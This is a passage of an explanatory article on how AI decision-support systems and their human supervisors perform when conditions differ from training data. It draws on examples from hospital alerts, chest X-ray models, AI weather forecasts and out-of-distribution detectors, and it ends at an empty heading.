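# Evaluating AI decision support and its human supervisors in out-of-distribution conditions

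## What makes conditions out of distribution for a machine or for a person?

AI decision support gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Hospitals use such systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and others advise pilots, drivers, weather forecasters and control-room staff. The person who receives the advice is the supervisor, who monitors the system or its output and can reject it, correct it or take over. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases. Conditions are out of distribution for the model when they differ from those records in a way that can change how well it performs. A situation can also fall outside a supervisor's past experience.

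The ward alert at an invented hospital illustrates the terms. Every hour, the software uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level, recent blood tests, age and diagnosis codes to compute the probability that the patient will deteriorate within a day and to pick the most likely cause from a fixed list of five. If the probability is above a set threshold, the software messages the nurse in charge, who may call a doctor, look at the patient again or do nothing. The developers trained the alert on five years of records from the hospital's own adult medical and surgical wards.

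*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. To intervene, they must understand that something needs to be done and have enough control to do it. A nurse who cannot see which readings drove the alert, or who may not call the intensive-care team, can do little to supervise the system. The paper describes three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, detecting its errors, and relying on it exactly when it is right.

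### How the data can shift

Let x stand for everything the alert takes in about a patient at one moment, and y for what happens to that patient over the next day. The training distribution is the pattern behind the training records: how often each kind of patient occurred, P(x); how often each outcome occurred, P(y); and how likely each outcome was for a patient with particular readings, P(y|x). The alert estimates P(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses an absurd example to show why such an estimate can't remain accurate under every change. If all cats became dogs overnight and the pictures of them stayed the same, no method could detect the change from the pictures. Handling a shift therefore requires assuming that some part of the pattern stays the same, and the usual types of shift differ in which part that is.

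In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a nursing home opens near the hospital and the share of ward patients over 85 rises from 5% to 20%. An 88-year-old with a particular set of readings runs the same risk as before, but the alert may still perform worse overall. It was fitted to few patients over 85, so its estimates for them were already unreliable, and such patients now make up more of the ward. The standard remedy is to weight each training record by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, so that each patient over 85 counts four times, and then retrain the model. Weighting can't help with a kind of patient who never occurred in the records, because the ratio's denominator is zero.

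Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the way patients with a given outcome look, stays the same. Suppose influenza season raises the share of patients who deteriorate from 5% to 10%, while patients with each outcome look the same as before. If a set of readings is ten times as common among patients who deteriorate as among those who don't, then by Bayes' rule a patient with those readings had a risk of (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), about 34%, in the quiet months. In influenza season the risk is 53%, but the alert still shows 34%. P(y|x) has changed here too, but the change follows from the base rates, so developers can often correct for it without building a new model.

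Concept shift, a change in the relation between readings and outcomes, is harder to repair. For example, doctors may begin to give a new treatment early, so that patients with the same readings now recover more often. If the readings look the same as before, someone can detect the change only by seeing the outcomes or knowing about the treatment.

Real events usually involve more than one type of shift. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert made by Epic Systems because it had begun to produce spurious warnings. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this to the Covid-19 pandemic, which had changed both the mix of patients and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A change in record-keeping can also cause a shift, even when the patients themselves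 have not changed. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, examined the records of more than 40,000 patients at one American medical centre from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, and models that predicted deaths in hospital performed worse when applied across the two periods.

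A new class of case had probability zero in training. The ward alert has five causes on its list, and a patient with pesticide poisoning fits none of them, so any cause it gives will be wrong. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on out-of-distribution detectors (methods that score how much an input differs from the training data and warn when the score passes a threshold), calls only new classes out of distribution. It treats covariate-shifted inputs as in distribution because the model should handle them. That usage is too narrow for a nurse, who has to deal with any change that makes the advice worse.

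Using a model can shift the data. The textbook's example is a lender who finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay their loans and starts to favour them, and soon all the applicants wear Oxfords. On the ward, nurses act on the alerts and prevent some patients from deteriorating. The records then show dangerous readings with no deterioration afterwards. If a developer retrains the model on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new alert will underestimate the danger.

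### A matter of degree

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the question of how different a case must be to count as out of distribution to the old puzzle of how many grains one can take from a heap before it stops being a heap. Some image benchmarks count a picture labelled "African bush elephant" as out of distribution for a model trained on "African elephant". Long and colleagues instead measured how far each test image lay from the nearest training image, separately for content and for style, and sorted the images into eight levels of distance for each.

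Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a standard set of small photographs step by step. The model's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%, with no natural point at which to call the photographs out of distribution. The researchers suggest a less ambiguous definition, in which a set of inputs is out of distribution once accuracy on it drops below a threshold. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and the definition applies to a set of cases, not to an individual patient.

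Experimenters who study people working with AI choose which cases count as out of distribution. In one task in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021), the model predicted whether a released defendant would be rearrested before trial or fail to appear in court. It was trained on defendants aged 25 and over, and those under 25 served as the out-of-distribution cases. A 24-year-old defendant is not unusual, but age was a useful division because the model's accuracy was about 10% lower for the younger group. Liu and colleagues had also tried dividing the data by gender, but dropped the idea because accuracy differed by only 1%.

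A model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. At the first level of brightening in Guérin and colleagues' experiment, the model still classified four in five images correctly. It misclassified about 6% of the unaltered test images and 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. A detector could therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still let errors through. The ward alert, for example, may be right about the 88-year-old and wrong about a typical 60-year-old man who has a sudden bleed with no warning in his readings.

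### Operating envelope and degraded conditions

A nurse cannot inspect training records in the middle of a shift, but she can have a statement of the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, called its operating envelope. For the ward alert, these might be adult patients outside maternity care, connected bedside monitors, blood tests less than a day old, and a nurse free to respond within 15 minutes. Engineers often call this the operational design domain. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, suggest designing for a somewhat wider range of conditions than expected and notifying the operator when the system nears the edge. They concede that the edge may be hard to detect and that there is no settled way yet to validate such a domain.

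Several items on the ward's list are degraded conditions, in which sensors, data, communications, staffing or time fall below what normal work assumes. A degraded condition can put a system outside its envelope even when the patient's case is ordinary. For example, an oxygen probe may slip off a finger, or the network may go down so that the alert computes from readings three hours old. Either fault changes the input x, and Guérin and colleagues count sensor failure among the causes of covariate shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a real model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the data-management software changed, because the new software recorded identical measurements in a subtly different way.

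A short-staffed night affects both the AI and the nurse who supervises it. Blood samples go to the laboratory late, which can affect the AI's predictions. The supplement cites research in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result. The nurse, meanwhile, has no time to weigh the AI's advice. Larwood and colleagues work through a similar case, an imaginary AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based it on a real incident in December 2023, when a controller under heavy workload missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In the imaginary version, the controller cannot make sense of the recommendation in time, even if it is a good one, and so either ignores the system or follows it blindly.

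### The supervisor's experience as a second distribution

A nurse's training and years on the wards loosely resemble a model's training distribution, with common cases and gaps. But Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that people have no finite, controlled training set, only a lifetime of varied experience. They therefore defined unfamiliarity by its effect on people's accuracy. Participants had named the objects in distorted images, under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The score for each combination was the average accuracy minus the average on undistorted images, divided by the standard deviation on undistorted images (after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%). The scores fell into four bands: reference, near, far and extreme. In the extreme band, people did no better than guessing.

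The study had four participants per combination and used pictures instead of patients, so its conditions were very different from a hospital's. Its approach still applies to nurses, though. How well a nurse handles a situation shows how familiar it is to her, and her length of service is only a rough measure of that familiarity.

Xu and colleagues also compared which cases people and models got wrong. Overall, people's errors were more similar to one another's than to any model's, so people and models fail on partly different cases. Human supervision depends on this difference, because a supervisor who misjudges the same patients as the model cannot protect them.

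On the ward, two distributions make four combinations. "Familiar to the alert" is shorthand for resembling its training records.

| | Familiar to the nurse | Unfamiliar to the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to the alert | A man of 70 with pneumonia; the nurse has 15 years on the ward | A woman in a sickle cell crisis; the records hold hundreds, the newly qualified nurse has seen none |
| Unfamiliar to the alert | A woman three days after giving birth, on the ward for want of a maternity bed; the nurse used to be a midwife | A man with pesticide poisoning; nobody on the ward has treated one |

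For the pneumonia patient, the alert will usually be right. The nurse can catch some of its occasional errors because she has information the system doesn't receive, such as his colour, his confusion, and his daughter's remark that he is not himself. She can also do harm by overruling good advice on a hunch.

A supervisor can help most with the new mother. The training records included no maternity patients, so little evidence supports her risk figure, but a former midwife can assess her directly and disregard the figure. The midwife has to realise that she should, though, and the screen may look the same as it does for any other patient. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to notice when predictions differ from their own judgement, and to ask often whether something about their practice is atypical or has recently changed.

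The newly qualified nurse doesn't know enough about sickle cell disease to judge whether the alert's figure for it is sound. If she rejects the figure because it looks odd, she will often be rejecting good advice. She can protect against errors by checking for problems she can recognise without knowing the disease, such as a loose probe or a blood result filed under the wrong name, and by fetching a colleague who does know it.

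Nobody has a sound basis for a forecast about the poisoned man, so clinicians can only be cautious by disregarding the figure, watching him more closely than the rules require and calling a specialist early. Loss of skill can make even this harder if they have relied on the alert for routine monitoring for years. But the Michigan case gives some reason for hope, because it suggests that noticing when advice has stopped making sense is easier than knowing the right answer. Covid-19 was new to the clinicians as well as to the model, and the hospital still recognised that the warnings were spurious.

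A patient can move from one cell of the table to another when the shift changes and an agency nurse takes over from the former midwife.

### Reliance and complementary performance

Overreliance means following incorrect AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Liu and colleagues call these errors overtrust and undertrust. Both labels depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, so a nurse can overrely even after a careful and sensible check. Automation bias is a person's tendency to follow a decision aid, or to miss what it misses, without checking other available information. For example, a nurse may walk past a patient because no alert has sounded. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Early studies seemed to show that it helped, but some later ones found that radiologists did worse with it.

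A person and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, the AI was right on 68.4% of the familiar cases and unaided crowdworkers on 60.9%, so a pair had to beat 68.4%. In earlier experiments on comparably hard prediction tasks, pairs seldom beat the AI alone. Liu and colleagues suspect this was partly because the test cases came from the same distribution as the training cases, where the AI performs best. Out of distribution, the AI is less accurate, so a pair has a lower score to beat. The pair can then achieve complementary performance and still make more mistakes than the AI alone would have made on familiar cases.

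## How much does AI advice get worse when conditions change?

Researchers don't need a human supervisor to measure how much a model's advice deteriorates. They run the model on cases that differ from its training data in a known way and compare its scores with those on cases similar to the training data. Hospitals suit this test because each has its own patients, scanners and record-keeping habits.

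Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested neural networks to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a higher score to a random image with pneumonia than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tested the networks only on images that were not used in training, including those from the training hospitals.

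| Training images | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 at the NIH. Both losses were statistically significant. Their smaller losses in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The network trained on data from both hospitals fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana, a statistically significant drop.

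A loss of 0.085 means many more false alarms. To catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai network had to flag 56.8% of the images without pneumonia at its own hospital and 82.5% at the NIH. Even the NIH figure assumes that someone has reset the alarm threshold using cases from the NIH whose diagnosis is already known.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

In the bottom row of the table, the network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. The pooled AUC is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH images. More than 90% of the pneumonia cases in the pool therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs,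 gives an AUC of 0.861.

A network can use that rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. But the network didn't need the token. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in each picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

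Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means the model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. To test whether the shortcut caused the poor results, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 at the training hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, but a developer who compared the networks only on images from the training hospitals would have chosen the one that did worse in Indiana.

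A model trained and used at a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with black and white reversed. A network could identify the department from the image without error, and pneumonia was more common in the inpatient wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). If the hospital swapped the scanners, a network that had learned to link each scanner's images with its department's pneumonia rate would start to misjudge patients whose lungs looked the same as before.

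Some of the measured drop may come from differences in labeling rather than from shortcuts. The Mount Sinai images were labeled positive for pneumonia even when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility, which is a broader definition than the NIH used. A network's score can fall because of this difference even if it reads the images equally well.

Later work tried to remove one shortcut. Radiographers usually X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, so the direction of the view hints at how ill the patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier whose training discouraged it from using that hint, and it did better at outside hospitals than a standard one. This method requires knowing which shortcut to remove. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda,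 Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that their Covid-19 classifier's AUC dropped from 0.76 on X-rays collected up to February 2021 to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that ran to January 2022.

### Storms withheld from training

In hospital data, many things differ at once. Weather researchers have more control because they can delete one kind of event from the training data and then test the model on it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the AI model FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physical model.

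Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres. The researchers removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded a quarter of the data and roughly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles per hour in a day. The versions of FourCastNet trained on strong storms predicted this about a day late, but nearly all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered to about Category 3. Forecasts for the other cyclones followed the same pattern. In the forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, cyclones nearly stopped strengthening around the lowest pressure in the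 training data, and those that started below that pressure weakened.

Sun and colleagues also trained a version with a random quarter of the data removed but all the strong storms left in, and it did as well as the version trained on everything. The failure therefore came from the lack of strong storms rather than from having less data. The version without strong storms matched the others on everyday global weather, on weaker cyclones, and on the paths of the strong ones, so its average scores would have given no reason to distrust it.

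Some of what the model learned in one ocean carried over to another. When strong cyclones were removed from the training data only for the Western Pacific, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, and for 3 of the 13 test storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. A version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also kept some skill in the North Atlantic. But training on storms outside the tropics did not help the model forecast tropical ones, even though those storms stayed in every training set and often had equally low pressure. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from a different process, so their wind and pressure are related differently.

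The same kind of transfer may explain how two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted extreme rain around Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm in 12 hours to an area where the highest figure in the training data was 33 mm, and both models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, attribute this to similar storms in the training data from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, some of them at least as wet. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from Dubai's own lighter rain. The most direct test would be to retrain the models from scratch without the storms from elsewhere, but that was too expensive.

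### Forecasting records

Deleting every strong storm on Earth is a harsher test than most real weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues used real events instead in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 when temperature or wind at a location broke the 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, although one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

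Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' leading physics-based forecast, across all 2020 weather over land, but HRES was more accurate than every AI model for record-breaking weather at almost all lead times. The AI forecasts of heat records were too cool, and their error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the previous record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

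If forecasts are scored only on the records that happened, a model that forecasts records all the time isn't penalized for its false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) Compares HRES with three AI models on 2022 data using several scoring methods. Its counts for heat records show how differently the models err.

| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per record observed |
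|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 |

HRES generally did better than the AI models when the score counted only observed records. At longer lead times, it did worse than all three under a score that can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Which score is appropriate depends on the user. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply should worry more about misses, so HRES is the better choice there. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information and differed mainly in how readily they predicted a record. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that, after statistical recalibration, AI forecasts were the most informative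 in most settings, even at record thresholds. However, Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the objection about false alarms and also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

The AI models' errors come partly from having to give a single number. Training usually minimises the squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, the best forecast by that measure is 39°C. If the local record is 40°C, that forecast is below the record, even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it.

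Newer AI models avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, against 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. The AI models' advantage shrank when weather stations were the reference (50% to 52% for AI, 62% to 63% for physics), and the results were mixed when ERA5 was. The reference datasets also disagree about which records occurred. ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records for that year and the European Centre's own analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both.

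These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks a town's record for May may be ordinary there in July, or in another country, so a model may have learned from similar cases. An event without precedent anywhere would require the model to extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a failure to do so.

Cyclone forecasts have improved as well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports gains from operational AI models in several respects across 178 tropical cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts were on average as accurate as those leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. However, averages can hide poor forecasts of unusual storms. According to *AI Models Still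 Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Familiar exam questions

Large language models are harder to test in this way because outsiders seldom know exactly what text a model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which questions are new to it. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 answered 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination and scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Three of them did significantly worse on questions with images than on those without.

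In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ask whether near-perfect scores of this kind come from reasoning about the medical problem or from statistical patterns in the training data. Either could produce the right answer to a standard question, but the difference would show with a patient who doesn't fit the pattern.

A tester can try to expose a model's reliance on familiar patterns in advance by altering a familiar question. Suppose an exam question describes a man with crushing chest pain, and the correct option is a heart attack. The tester can replace that option with "none of the others" and leave the rest of the question unchanged. A model that reasons should reject the remaining diagnoses and choose the new option, while a model that matches patterns may pick whichever remaining diagnosis most often appears alongside chest pain.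 A drop in score on the altered version may not be due only to pattern matching, because ruling out every diagnosis is harder than recognising the right one, and doctors might lose marks too. But a tester can't tell how large the drop would be for any model from its score on the original questions, even if that score is high.

### Why confidence can stay high

Worse advice would do less harm if the model's stated confidence fell along with its accuracy, but the way many models compute confidence does not guarantee this. A simple classifier adds up weighted readings into a score z and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the ward alert worked this way, each extra 10 heartbeats per minute added 1 to z, and the fastest pulse in its training records was 150, where z was 3 and the probability 95%. If a faulty sensor reports a pulse of 200, z becomes 8 and the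 probability rises above 99.9%. The formula does not take into account that no training patient had a pulse that high. Many neural networks compute their final probabilities with a similar formula.

A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30% turn out positive. Developers usually check this on data that resemble the training data, and the result may not hold elsewhere. When Zech and colleagues applied the Mount Sinai network to NIH images, the slope of its calibration plot was 0.047 instead of the ideal 1. An increase of 10 percentage points in the predicted risk went with an increase of only about half a point in the actual rate of pneumonia. When they applied the NIH network to Mount Sinai images, the slope was 10.4. The networks could still rank patients moderately well, but their percentages would have badly misled a doctor who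 took them literally.

Agreement among forecasts can be misleading too. For Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on data without strong storms, each from a different random starting point, and ran each copy from 51 slightly different initial states of the atmosphere. All 255 forecasts predicted that the hurricane would weaken at first. Every copy had the same gap in its training, so their agreement did not justify the confidence a forecaster would normally draw from it. Comparing models from different developers only partly protects against this, because the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events.

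Confidence can stay reliable in extreme conditions. In Wessel and colleagues' data, heat records occurred 0.97 times as often as one of the AI ensembles had forecast, which is nearly perfect. They occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw physics ensemble had forecast, so the physics-based system was overconfident. A standard statistical correction overshot, and records then occurred only 0.72 times as often as forecast.

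### What more varied training data can do

Developers often respond to these failures by collecting more data from more places, which can help. Zech and colleagues' network trained on two hospitals had a higher AUC in Indiana (0.815) than the networks trained on only one (0.725 and 0.756), but the gain is uncertain because the Indiana test set had only 39 pneumonia cases. In the cyclone experiment, training on strong storms from one ocean clearly improved forecasts in another, while randomly removing a quarter of the data made no difference. This suggests that adding a few examples of a missing kind helps more than adding thousands more of a common one.

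Relevant training examples aren't always enough, however. A third AI model, FuXi, was also trained on ERA5 and got the timing of the Dubai storm right, but its five-day forecast of the peak rainfall stayed below the old local maximum of 33 mm. Sun and colleagues, in their Dubai study, attribute such errors partly to the rarity of extreme events and partly to neural networks' difficulty learning fine detail, which more data alone may not fix.

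Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from physical climate models to the training data, or building physical laws into the AI models. Simulated storms would fill a gap that researchers already know about. Sun and colleagues checked one physical law, the balance of forces that holds the winds in a cyclone's circular flow. The fully trained FourCastNet and the version trained without strong storms both produced forecasts that violated this law within about 200 km of the centre, so the violation alone can't explain why only one of them failed on Category 5 cyclones.

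In medicine, Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from varied hospitals. If a model does well at ten of them, that is good evidence that it can cope with the differences among those ten, but weaker evidence that it will do well at an eleventh that buys a scanner none of the others has.

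## Can the system tell that it is outside its training, and do warnings help?

No training set includes every hospital, storm or patient, so developers try to detect cases unlike the training data and warn the supervisor about them. An out-of-distribution detector scores each case and flags it if the score crosses a threshold that the developers set earlier using known data.

### Score and threshold

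The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A neural network computes a number, called a logit, for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. If the ward alert's logits for its five causes are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first cause gets e²/(e² + 4), or about 65%. A confidence-based detector uses the highest probability as its score and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar case.

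Logits of 12, 10, 10, 10 and 10 also give 65%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on their overall size. It is the negative logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials, which is −2.4 for the first set and −12.4 for the second. Networks tend to produce larger logits for inputs like those they were trained on, so the patient with a score of −2.4 is more likely to be unlike those in the training data.

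Other detectors use the network's features, the numbers in the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method records the average features μ of the training cases for each cause, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. For a new patient with features f, it computes the squared distance (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) to each cause and keeps the smallest. Σ⁻¹ adjusts the distance for how the features normally vary. If the features were temperature and pulse, a patient at 40°C with a pulse of 120 would be close to the average infection patient, because fever usually raises the pulse, but a patient at 40°C with a pulse of 50 would be far away.

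Developers set the threshold by running the detector on familiar cases that they kept out of training, and often choose a value at which 95% of those cases raise no warning. They usually can't use unfamiliar cases, since they don't know what those will look like. With that threshold, about 5% of familiar cases will trigger a warning.

### Why most warnings can be false

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the pneumonia study. Here it is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar case as more suspicious than a random familiar one. AUROC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital has to pick one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar cases that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. Confusingly, many papers use the name FPR@95 for the reverse,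 the share of unfamiliar cases that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The value of a warning depends on how rare unfamiliar cases are, but neither measure does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 ward cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the rest.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
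| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15%, are correct. If half of the cases were unfamiliar, 95% of the same detector's warnings would be correct, but its AUROC would be the same. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models' uncertainty, therefore points to a measure based on precision (the share of warnings that are correct) as more informative when unfamiliar cases are rare.

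### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

The detector in the table is better than many real ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested scores based on logits, including confidence and energy, with 14 image classifiers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones were also accepted on average. On the ward, such a detector would catch fewer than 40 of the 100 unfamiliar cases, and only about 7% of its warnings would be correct. Results for text were worse. A language model classified how pairs of sentences relate with 96.3% accuracy on familiar data, but more than 90% of the pairs from two other collections were accepted as familiar.

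Detectors have also done badly on newer tests. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), every combination of supervised classifier and detector accepted most of a set of unfamiliar images at the 95% setting. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, every detector that learned without labelled unfamiliar examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

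Li and colleagues argue that small improvements won't fix this, because the methods don't measure whether a case comes from a different distribution. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish those two animals, so it can confidently label a photograph of an aeroplane as a dog if the photograph has the features that mark a dog. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped almost entirely, and the Mahalanobis method separated them with an AUROC of only 0.537.

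Another problem with relying on confidence is that a model can be unsure about a familiar case. Many ordinary training photographs contain several objects, and the classifier divides its probability among them. When Li and colleagues used confidence to distinguish such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The ward alert could split its probability between pneumonia and heart failure for a patient who has both, although its records include hundreds of similar patients. It could also confidently diagnose the poisoned man with heart failure because his lungs are full of fluid.

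The researchers go through the usual remedies and find a weakness in each:

- Developers can train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. With more training data, though, the models agree more closely, including on inputs unlike any of that data.
- They can train the model to be unsure about a collection of odd examples. This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images, which the model should have handled.
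- They can add an "anything else" answer. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models trained on more data do better. However, even a classifier that the researchers trained on labelled examples of both kinds, using the largest network's features, fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC on a hard test.

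Another approach is to estimate how common a set of readings is in the training data, P(x), and flag the rare ones. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that a case comes from outside the training distribution also depend on how common its readings are there, which the developers don't know. This method would probably miss a broken thermometer that reports 37.0°C for every patient, because that reading is very common, but it might flag a healthy reading from a 104-year-old.

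A later paper, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), attributes part of the poor results to flawed tests. It found that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. The AUROC on that benchmark was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 after the contamination was removed. The paper still describes its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues, whose argument also covers clean benchmarks.

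*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors clearly improved reliability on inputs very different from the training data but added little on those close to familiar classes. On the ward, a detector might catch a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, which a nurse would probably notice anyway. It is less likely to catch a poisoning that resembles heart failure, and the nurse needs more help with that case.

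### Warning of errors instead of novelty

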